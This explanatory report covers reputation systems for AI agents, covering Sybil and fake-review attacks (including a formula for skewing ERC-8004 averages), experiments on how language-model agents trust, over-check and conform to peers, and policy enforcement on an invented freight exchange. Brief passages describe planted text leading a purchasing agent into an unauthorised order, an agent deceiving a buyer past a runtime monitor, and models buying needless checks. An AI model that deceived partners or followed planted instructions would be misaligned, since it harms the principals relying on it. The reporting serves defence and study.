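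Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. It helps only when the old record is worse than no record. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued that a community can discourage whitewashing by putting newcomers at a disadvantage, for example by treating them worse until they have built a record. They found that no other arrangement does much better when new names are free. Honest newcomers then bear some of the harm from other people's cheating. They may face this disadvantage repeatedly because, as Dell'Amico points out in *Webs of Trust*, platforms don't share their records, so users start again as untrusted on each one.

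Friedman and Resnick also proposed an intermediary that would give each person only one name for a particular community, using cryptography so that the intermediary couldn't tell which name belonged to whom. Participants would stay anonymous but couldn't discard a bad record. The intermediary would still have to check that two applicants were different people. A company could also get several names by having its employees apply.

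### Reciprocal praise and retaliation

Reports from genuine customers can also mislead. On eBay, buyers and sellers originally rated each other after every sale. A buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return, while both sides gained by exchanging praise. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. This removed the threat but also left sellers with less information about bad buyers. A system can instead hide both ratings until both parties have submitted theirs. Neither can then retaliate in that exchange, although parties that deal regularly can still reward or punish each other next time.

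Customers may have no reason to report accurately. One possible remedy is to pay those whose reports agree, but Loiseau warns that this discourages complaints about a seller with a good name. Numbers from one of his examples show that it can fail even when the seller has no such reputation. Suppose a freight agent is equally likely to be good, satisfying 85% of its customers, or poor, satisfying 45%. After one bad delivery, a hospital should think the agent is probably poor, but the next customer is still 54% likely to be satisfied, so the hospital is more likely to be paid if it hides the bad delivery.

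A method called peer prediction corrects this by paying reporters for information. The system uses each report to estimate the chance that the next customer will be satisfied, which is 54% after a report of a bad delivery and 71% after a report of a good one. The reporter's score is the logarithm of the probability its report implied for the next customer's actual answer. A hospital that received a bad delivery scores −0.69 on average if it reports honestly and −0.76 if it lies. The system can add a constant to make the payments positive.

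Under peer prediction, honesty is a customer's best strategy only if the other customers are honest too. If everyone reports every delivery as good, nobody gains by being the first to tell the truth. The system also needs the 85% and 45% figures in advance. Peer prediction does not protect against Sybil attacks, because a fraudster can make its reports match if the system compares them only with reports from its own fake accounts.

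### What Cheng and Friedman proved

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked whether a better formula could make a reputation system immune to fake identities. They assumed that the system calculates reputations from a fixed graph of who trusts whom. An agent can create extra identities, split the trust it receives among them without increasing the total, and choose the ratings those identities give. The formula is symmetric, which Traupman describes as meaning that relabelling the agents doesn't change their reputations, so no agent starts with an advantage and only the pattern of ratings matters.

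Under these assumptions, no symmetric formula that ranks some agents above others can stop an agent from improving its rank with fakes. For example, a fraudster can create a copy of every agent in the network and give the copies the same ratings as the originals. The graph then has two identical halves, which a symmetric formula must score identically, so the fake copy of the best carrier gets the same reputation as the original. Loiseau cites a stronger result, that the impossibility holds even if each agent may add only one fake.

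EigenTrust becomes symmetric if **p** gives every registered agent an equal share. Suppose only A, B and S1 exist, A and B give the same ratings as before, and S1 rates nobody. S1 then has 12% of the trust and ranks last. If the fraudster adds S2, and S1 and S2 rate each other, S1 rises to 31% and ranks first, ahead of A at 20% and B at 19%.

The result doesn't cover systems that treat agents differently from the start, charge for identities or use evidence from outside the graph. But treating agents differently isn't enough by itself. With **p** restricted to A and B, S1 still tripled its trust from 4% to 12% by adding S2. Two other formulas do better by measuring trust from one chosen agent, such as the buyer. The first, max-flow, treats each rating as the capacity of a pipe and measures how much could flow from the buyer to a candidate. Measured from A, neither fake can score above 0.1,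 since A's rating of S1 is the only pipe into the ring. Loiseau reports that agents can't use fakes to raise their own max-flow scores, but can still improve their rank by lowering others' scores. The second formula, PathRank, uses the strongest single path of trust and prevents both.

The drawback is that there is no longer one public ranking. Each buyer gets its own, and a carrier with no path of trust from the buyer scores zero. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* likewise describes a protocol that does not rely on a single score to suit everyone. The protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, and its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible preferences can use the same protocol.

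### What each defence costs newcomers

| Defence | Attack it addresses | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Whitewashing and large numbers of fakes | Paid before the first sale and never returned |
| Deposit | Cheating and then leaving | Money tied up, and the risk of false claims |
| Verified transactions | Reviews of jobs that never took place | No reviews until the first customer takes a chance |
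| Graph-based limits | Rings of fakes that rate each other | Little or no business without an introduction |

An entry fee has to exceed what a fraudster gains before abandoning an identity. If a fraudster makes $195 from one imaginary truck, the fee should be at least $200. That works out to 40 cents per booking for a carrier that makes 500 bookings, and $40 per booking for one that makes five. A thousand fake identities would cost $200,000, but the ring in the EigenTrust example needed only two. Some systems instead require computing work or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A CAPTCHA makes little sense here because legitimate newcomers are programs too.

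A deposit costs an honest carrier less because the carrier gets it back. At 10% interest, tying up $200 for a year costs $20. But $200 covers only one fraud, and a carrier that sells ten imaginary trucks on the same morning collects $1,950. The deposit therefore has to grow with the value of unfinished bookings, which favours firms with spare cash. Somebody must also decide disputes, a problem that Lei and colleagues' simulated market avoided because buyers could prove that a claim was false.

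A marketplace can accept reviews only from customers who have paid. An operator can still hire its own agent and leave a review, because it gets its money back, minus any fees. If the marketplace takes a 10% commission, each fake review of a $195 booking costs the operator $19.50, and thirty cost $585. Where customers pay sellers directly, a fake review may cost only the transaction fee.

Graph-based limits can also apply to money. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a limit on payments that fakes can't increase by inflating their trust in one another. For example, the hospital might accept up to $500 of risk on a clinic's recommendation, and the clinic might accept up to $100 on S1. However many fakes S1 creates, they can't expose the hospital to more than $100 through that clinic, even when the purchasing agent can't tell which agents are fake.

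### ERC-8004's three registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for sharing reputations between agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August 2025. The system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on two other chains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

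| Registry | What it records | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent and a link to a file describing it | Anyone can register an agent; its owner and approved operators can update the entry |
| Reputation | A score, with optional labels and a link to evidence | Any account except the agent's owner and operators |
| Validation | A request to check a piece of work, and the result | The owner or operator requests; only the validator it named can answer |

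The rules for feedback have become looser. In the first draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it afterwards. A later version kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but warned that the rule only partly prevented spam, since an operator could authorise fake feedback on its own agent. The contracts now in use require no authorisation and accept almost any number. Customers can therefore complain without the agent's permission, but strangers can also leave bad ratings for an agent they have never hired.

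The standard leaves the main defence to whoever reads the scores. The function that averages an agent's scores requires a list of reviewers to include, so the hospital can count only those it trusts. This avoids the symmetry in Cheng and Friedman's result. But the hospital must already know some reviewers, and services that rate reviewers have yet to emerge.

The Validation Registry could provide stronger evidence, for example by having a validator repeat a job or check a hardware attestation. But an agent picks its own validator, so a good result is weak evidence unless the buyer trusts that validator. The standard also leaves it to others to penalize dishonest validators.

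### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry on the three chains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
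| Feedback with no evidence of a job | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a description, and the top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of agents. Some platforms register agents in bulk and then pass them to users, so concentrated ownership doesn't prove fraud. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on the main networks, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves that registry out for lack of meaningful data.

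The scores also measure different things. Some reviewers used the score field for ratings out of 5 and others for ratings out of 100 or revenue in dollars. An average over all of them means nothing, and anyone can move it with a single record. To change the average of *n* scores from *m* to a target *τ*, an attacker submits the value

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Limiting scores to 100 prevents this, but at least half the rated agents on each chain would still need at most one more perfect score to reach an average of 90, partly because most agents have few ratings. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 80 would need 100 more perfect scores, but these would cost only about 27 cents on Base.

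There is very little evidence that reviewers were customers. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402, a payment protocol for agents, uses there. Reviewers may have paid in other ways, but almost none of the feedback links to a payment or task that a buyer could check.

The Sybil figures are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from a common source, sometimes through intermediaries, but this could include strangers who got their first coins from the same exchange or platform. Many of the largest groups, however, also reused the same scores and labels across long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. The flagged feedback doesn't always look like self-praise. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged records raised its average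 score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Little money was at stake in most cases. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it. That is 259 times the cost of one feedback record, but still little for a fraudster to steal. The researchers didn't measure whether false feedback had led anyone to lose money. Their findings show that the registry would be unsafe to rely on for large payments, but not how often anyone has done so.

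Xiong and colleagues recommend standard scales, medians in place of averages, proof of a real transaction, a limit on the influence of each funding source, and a cost for feedback that rises with the money at stake. They haven't tested these changes. A median resists one extreme score, but a fraudster can still control it by supplying more than half the records, which is easy when most agents have only a few. Limits by funding source would make that harder, but could also reduce the influence of honest reviewers who used the same exchange for funding.

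None of these changes addresses the sale of a good reputation. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and past feedback stays attached to the agent's ID number. One participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum objected that a rated agent may not perform the same way after a sale. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should also link the operator, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. Until identities include these links, the purchasing agent should check when the token last changed hands and give feedback from before that date much less weight.

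## How language-model agents trust each other in experiments

A purchasing agent that runs on a language model may read its log and other hospitals' reports, then let the model decide whether to pay for a check, without using any of these formulas. Researchers have tested how models behave in such situations, mostly with invented games and quiz questions. The results show tendencies, but not how often agents misjudge one another in real work.

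### Chen's escape-room game

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how often agents pay to check their teammates. Four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to escape a room. Each knows one part, which is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it sees which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do nothing, spend one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins, and agents that die score nothing.

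Agents A, B and C ran on the model under test. Agent D followed a script, so Chen could choose the games in which it answered wrongly. The other agents had to infer these errors from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death.

Some models check their partners often, whoever those partners are. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. If a model checked less than this baseline, Chen counted the difference as trust, without claiming anything about what the models internally believe. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

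| Model | No memory | Reliable partner | Change | One failure in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four larger models checked far less once D had proved reliable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini checked little to begin with, and Chen's paper is inconsistent about its decline, reporting it as statistically significant in the main results but not in the appendix. The counts include checks on every teammate, so they reflect trust in the whole team more than trust in D. GPT-5.1 without memory directed only 7% of its checks at D.

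### What failures changed

After a failure in the first game, Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro checked more than they did with a reliable partner. Gemini Pro returned fully to its baseline level of checking, while Sonnet checked no more than before.

The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After D failed once, GPT-5.1 aimed 47.5% of its checks at D, and Gemini Pro's share rose from 3% to 27.5%. Opus and Sonnet still aimed about a quarter of theirs at D, so most of their checks went to teammates that had never failed. When D failed in both of the first two games, Opus and Sonnet aimed more than half their checks at D.

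The models aimed a larger share of their checks at D when its two failures came close together than when they were spaced apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same under both schedules, so the timing mainly affected whom the models checked. The averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because three of the nine games counted for the spaced schedule came before D's second failure.

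The beta model would not produce this pattern. It ignores the order of failures, so with a uniform prior, two failures in eleven games give an estimated failure rate of 23% under either schedule. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, which gives older results less weight, the estimate should be slightly higher for the spaced failures (21% against 20%) because one of them is more recent. Chen suggests that the agents carried their experience forward as a short narrative, in which two adjacent failures were more likely than two scattered ones to become "D is unreliable". Alternatively, the agents may have found it easier to trace repeated trouble to D when it came in consecutive games.

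Trust recovered more slowly than it first formed, which Chen compares to the human tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones. However, a Bayesian updater would also recover slowly. With a uniform prior, its estimate of the failure rate falls below 25% after three games without a failure, but if the first game is a failure, it takes six more games without one.

### Payoffs and limits

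| Model | Coins with a reliable partner | Coins after failures in games 1 and 2 | Agents surviving | Deaths because nobody volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 2.87 | 84.4% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.68 | 83.6% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 83.4% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.44 | 2.38 | 74.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 1.92 | 74.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.69 | 43.8% | 99% |

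The coins are averages per agent and game, and the last two columns combine all the schedules in which D failed. GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every schedule and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest. Flash checked constantly but rarely volunteered. This indecision caused 99% of its deaths, and volunteering a wrong password caused the other 1%. Gemini Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.1 with a reliable partner but fell behind Sonnet when failures clustered or recurred.

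Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. This holds where delay does harm, but the game rewards decisiveness because someone dies whenever nobody volunteers. If waiting were harmless and a wrong password killed everyone, Flash's caution might have been the best strategy. Trust also wasn't essential to a good score. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust, yet with a reliable partner it still earned more than Opus and Sonnet, because it had never checked much.

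The samples were small, with five series of games per model for the reliable partner and ten for each failure schedule. The puzzles were one- and two-digit arithmetic, and D couldn't react to the others. For these reasons, Chen calls the differences between models descriptive.

A model that checks less than its memoryless baseline has formed trust, but the comparison can't show whether it has formed too much or too little. Under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, a volunteer with four coins should spend one on checking D only if D is wrong more than about 25% of the time, ignoring any benefit to teammates. An agent that starts with a uniform prior should therefore stop checking D after three clean games, while an agent that expects a stranger to get 90% of simple sums right should never check D at all. Chen's design doesn't specify which expectation is correct, so the study can't establish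 how much the models should have checked.

### Comparison with an optimal policy

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, designed 324 scenarios in which the right amount of trust can be calculated. Each scenario states how a partner performs, what each action costs and what the model will learn from it. The model then makes three successive decisions. Because the rules are complete, Chu and Huang could calculate which action has the lowest expected cost at each decision, counting its effect on later ones.

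GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8 27B.

The models often checked too much. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to skip a test, but Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have changed the next decision, so they would have been worthless even if free. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. The models checked too little less often. Haiku skipped a worthwhile test in 8 of 42 cases and Qwen in 5.

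A model can also adjust its protection in the right direction but choose the wrong level. In one task, the best policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner's success and switch to performance-based pay after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet 5 chose performance-based pay after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. An observer who checked only whether the models responded to evidence would have judged both well calibrated.

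The number of paid checks can also be misleading because it doesn't measure how well an agent learns about partners by giving them work. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more but showed which partner had succeeded. Sonnet 5 took the cheaper, less informative option in 14 of them. In matching versions of seven of these scenarios, Sonnet 5 could buy the same kind of information through an audit, and it did so every time.

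In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities a Bayesian would have calculated. Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Better estimates alone may therefore not fix a purchasing agent's decisions, and letting ordinary code apply the checking rule would be safer. The scenarios are easier than real delegation in one important respect, because a hospital never receives a complete list of how its carriers behave.

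### Stated trust and behaviour

In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking an agent how much it trusts a partner predicts how it behaves. They built trust in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 through small talk, prewritten friendly conversations or instructions that described an existing relationship. They then gave the models a trust questionnaire from psychology, offered them investments with budgets of up to $100,000, and tried to change their answers to contentious questions.

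Every method of building trust made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments were identical. Methods that raised the trust models reported on a questionnaire did not reliably raise investment or openness to persuasion, and some of the correlations were strongly negative. Small talk combined with instructions to trust was the most effective method for persuasion and the least effective for investment. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high questionnaire scores partly reflect a tendency to agree with whoever is asking.

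None of these methods gave the models evidence that their partner was reliable, so a Bayesian agent would have ignored them. Small talk from a freight agent could make a purchasing agent easier to persuade even if the purchasing agent's stated rating of the carrier didn't change. However, each model dealt only with a copy of itself, and the effects may differ when the partner runs on a different model.

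Models can often recognise a reliable partner when they have its track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions. On harder science questions, two small models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Conformity and deference

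Researchers usually test conformity by letting a model answer a question alone, then showing it answers from supposed peers and asking again. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models this way. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one.

| Peers' answers | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
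|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who claim certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Confident peers persuaded the models less than peers that stated their answer plainly. Models with more knowledge of a subject conformed less, but larger models did not conform less than smaller ones.

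A peer's title has some influence on whether models change their answers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave one of six peers a label such as "team leader". When the peers disagreed, models abandoned 20.6% of their correct answers with the label, compared with 15.6% without it. Unanimity mattered much more. When all six peers were wrong, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers. When all six were correct, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

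The claim in Qu and colleagues' title may not apply widely. Among their four models, which had seven to nine billion parameters, Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4% of its correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5%. Hussain and Nielbo's models, which had at least 14 billion parameters, were easier to correct than to mislead. On the general-knowledge questions, they accepted a unanimous right answer 59.6% of the time and a unanimous wrong one 22.8% of the time.

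### What a Bayesian would make of the peers

Conforming can be the right choice. Suppose a model and its peers independently answer four-option questions, each with 75% accuracy, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. If one peer disagrees with the model, their two answers are equally likely to be right. Each additional peer who agrees with the first multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by 0.75/(0.25/3), or 9. With four peers in agreement, their answer is 9³, or 729, times as likely as the model's own. A Bayesian would switch almost every time, so by this standard the models in Hussain and Nielbo's tests kept their own answers too often.

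If the four peers are copies of one program and always agree, they count as one peer, and the odds go back to even. The conformity tests give the model no information about how accurate or independent its peers are, so they show how much peers can influence a model but not whether that influence is excessive.

Rational agents can also herd. *Steering the Herd* (2025) sets out a standard model in which each agent has a private clue and sees what earlier agents chose. If every clue is right 70% of the time and the first two agents choose the same option, a rational third agent should follow them even if its own clue points the other way. The next agent learns nothing new from that choice, so it follows too, as does everyone after it. The first two clues are both wrong 9% of the time, and the whole group then makes the wrong choice.

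Other results depart more clearly from Bayesian updating. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models wrong answers from seven peers, with or without a group label on each peer. Without labels, the models conformed in 13.3% of cases. When the prompt assigned them to a meaningless "Group Blue", they conformed to a blue majority in 16.4% of cases and to a green majority in only 4.2%. The colours were unrelated to accuracy, so they should not have affected conformity.

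Soffer and colleagues also labelled peers by model family. The models followed a majority from their own family in 16.4% of cases and a majority from another family in 6.9%. If the families are equally accurate, a Bayesian would follow the other family more often, because models from the same family are more likely to share an error. A purchasing agent with the same preference as the tested models would be influenced more by three freight agents running its own model than by three running different models.

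A dissenting peer with the right answer could even increase conformity. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter to the other, conformity was 21.4%, compared with 16.7% without a dissenter. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the group effects and halved conformity to unlabelled peers.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tested how models respond to advice of known accuracy. Models changed their confidence about 2.6 times as much as an ideal Bayesian would when the advice contradicted their answer, and by about the right amount when it agreed. A purchasing agent with this bias would lose too much confidence in a good carrier after one bad report.

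### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Suppose four agents must choose between two carriers. All four know that the first carrier is cheaper and faster, and each also knows of a different load that it spoiled. Each agent knows two points in the carrier's favour and only one against it, but together they know of four spoiled loads. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis found that human groups talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows. As a result, they often miss the right answer.

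In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic tested its own models on group decisions. Four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted between two options. Anthropic ran 400 discussions per model and counted how often a majority chose the better option.

Groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the study, gives about 36% for Sonnet 5 and 17% to 18% for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Random guessing would have scored 50%, but the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had all of it. The vote doesn't show whether a group failed because no agent mentioned the decisive facts or because other agents dismissed them.

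Anthropic tested the opposite problem with an agent that had to use reports from four scripted scouts to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the liar by comparing them. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

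In one task, an agent has to doubt a scout that contradicts the others, while in the other it has to take seriously a colleague whose private fact contradicts the consensus. Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical in general would therefore solve the first problem but worsen the second. Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, however, so a more capable model can improve on both.

Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off. They define resistance as the share of correct answers that a model keeps under pressure from wrong peers, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers that it corrects when peers are right. They tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity. The most effective, which asked models to reflect on their answer, raised resistance on the general-knowledge questions by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. The other four also raised resistance at the expense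 of receptivity.

Asking a model to reason before it answered improved both resistance and receptivity in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where it could work out the answer for itself. Resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither changed much in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into these two groups after noticing the pattern, but an independent rater who knew only the criterion agreed with them on 56 of the 57.

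The purchasing agent can likewise add up the prices in a freight quote and reject a wrong total, no matter how many agents endorse it. But it can't work out by reasoning alone whether a truck stayed cold. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up outside evidence would help in such cases, but they haven't tested this.

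## How shared policies are set and enforced

The purchasing agent's checks protect only the hospital, and only against failures the hospital can detect. Other risks require rules that bind both sides and somebody to apply them. A shared policy is a set of such rules that several operators accept. Suppose the hospital and Coldhaul both join a freight exchange, an invented network whose members' agents book transport from one another under a shared policy.

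### What a policy has to settle

| Question | The exchange's rule |
|---|---|
| Who may join? | Companies with a verified legal identity, a haulage licence (for carriers) and insurance |
| What may each party do? | Buyers' agents may book within their delegated authority; carriers' agents may subcontract once, to another member |
| What must they log? | Every offer, acceptance, change and payment, with the time and software version |
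| Who may stop an action? | Either principal until the truck leaves; the exchange at any time in an emergency |
| Who pays for harm? | The carrier that accepted the booking, up to $50,000 |

These rules depend on one another. The liability rule works only if somebody can connect the freight agent to a company that can pay. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that AI agents are not legal entities, and propose linking an agent or its actions to a person or company. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when somebody has a claim. The liability rule also depends on the log, because without it Coldhaul could deny that its agent ever promised 2 to 8 °C.

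The power to stop an action needs limits as well. If a rival carrier could halt Coldhaul's bookings just by alleging a fault, it could easily take Coldhaul's customers. But if only Coldhaul could stop its agent, nobody could stop it after thieves had taken over Coldhaul's systems.

### One booking, from admission to sanction

Coldhaul first applies to join the exchange's registry. The exchange's software confirms that Coldhaul controls its domain, that the transport regulator signed its licence and that its insurance is valid. Staff then review its test results. Admission is only as reliable as these checks. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe (later TrustARC), which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because an easy certificate appeals most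 to companies that can't earn trust in other ways.

When the purchasing agent requests Thursday's truck, the exchange checks the request against the agent's delegation token, and the payment service enforces the token's $1,000 limit. If planted text leads the agent to order forty trucks at $195 each, the service pays for five and refuses the rest, regardless of the agent's reasons. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends keeping an agent's permissions separate from its decisions in this way.

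A runtime monitor checks the job while it is under way. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight layer" for such a monitor combined with a way for somebody to intervene. Ordinary code can catch a changed price or temperature. But if the freight agent writes that 10 °C will do for such a short journey, code can't reliably distinguish honest advice from an attempt to avoid sending a better truck, so a person or another language model has to judge.

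People can make only a limited number of these judgements. Suppose one action in 1,000 breaches the policy, and the monitor flags 90% of breaches and 2% of legitimate actions. Out of 1,000 actions it flags about 21, and about 20 of those are legitimate. Someone who has to approve every flagged action will soon stop reading them. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST gave this warning in August 2026 and compared the problem to the fatigue caused by repeated login prompts. As an alternative, NIST described a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the agent has to stay within it.

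Each party's system also adds signed entries to a log. Code can detect an altered or missing entry, but it can't verify that an agent made its choice for the reason it recorded.

On Thursday the medicine arrives spoiled, and the hospital claims $400 for its loss. If a third party holds the $195 payment in escrow, code can compare the temperature logger's readings with the agreed range and return the money if they fall outside it. Chan and colleagues note that such automatic contracts need a reliable digital source for facts about the physical world. Even with a logger, code can't determine whether hospital staff left the boxes on a warm loading dock, as Coldhaul claims.

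Tools that Chan and colleagues call rollbacks can undo some mistakes. The hospital can cancel a wrong booking before the truck leaves, though it can't restore spoiled medicine. Easy rollbacks give users less reason to supervise their agents, so Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay a premium or a share of each loss.

Finally, the exchange applies a sanction, such as a refund, a fine or a suspension.

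| Enforcement point | What ordinary code can decide | What takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Registry admission | Whether the domain, licence and insurance are valid | Whether test results predict real work |
| Permission check | Whether the token covers the request | Whether the hospital would want this truck |
| Spending limit | Whether the running total exceeds the limit | Whether the purchase is worth its price |
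| Runtime monitor | Whether a price, date or temperature has changed | Whether a message is misleading |
| Log | Whether entries are complete and unaltered | Whether a recorded reason is the real one |
| Dispute | Whether the logger left the agreed range | Who caused the failure |
| Sanction | Whether this is the carrier's third breach | Whether the breach was deliberate |

A booking API can easily enforce the rules in the middle column because it accepts only requests in a fixed format. The exchange can partly achieve this with agents by making only structured bookings binding. The two agents can still discuss the job in free text, but a promise or concession is binding only once it appears in a field that code can check.

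### Removal from the registry

Chan and colleagues leave open the question of when to revoke an agent's certificate. The exchange could reasonably treat facts that code can confirm differently from accusations. It can suspend Coldhaul at once if a thief has its signing key, its insurance has lapsed, or its software no longer matches the version that passed the tests. If a customer alleges deceit, the exchange should hear Coldhaul's answer before removing it, because a mistaken removal could ruin a carrier that gets most of its work there.

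A high failure rate is another possible ground for removal, but a reliable carrier can have several failures by chance. Suppose the exchange removes any carrier with three or more failures in 50 bookings. This rule would remove about 84% of carriers with a long-run failure rate of 9%, but also about 8% of those with a rate of only 2%. It is therefore better to use such a rule to trigger an investigation than to remove carriers automatically.

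Removal also takes time to take effect. If buyers' software stores registry entries for a day and Coldhaul gets ten bookings an hour, Coldhaul could receive up to 240 more bookings after its removal. The policy must specify what happens to the bookings Coldhaul has already accepted. Cancelling them protects buyers from a thief, but it could leave the hospital without a truck on Thursday.

### When two policies conflict

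The hospital and Coldhaul also have their own policies. If the purchasing agent may spend up to $1,000 and the freight agent may accept only jobs worth at least $150, they can follow both rules by keeping bookings between $150 and $1,000. In general, the agents may do whatever both policies allow. If the policies don't overlap, the agents should stop and refer the matter to their principals.

This method fails when one policy requires what the other forbids. Suppose the hospital requires its carriers to keep all messages for five years, while Coldhaul deletes customers' messages after 30 days for privacy. Neither rule is clearly stricter. The companies could agree that Coldhaul will send the messages to an independent archive before deleting its own copies. Otherwise, they need an order of precedence, such as the law first, then the exchange's policy, then each member's own rules.

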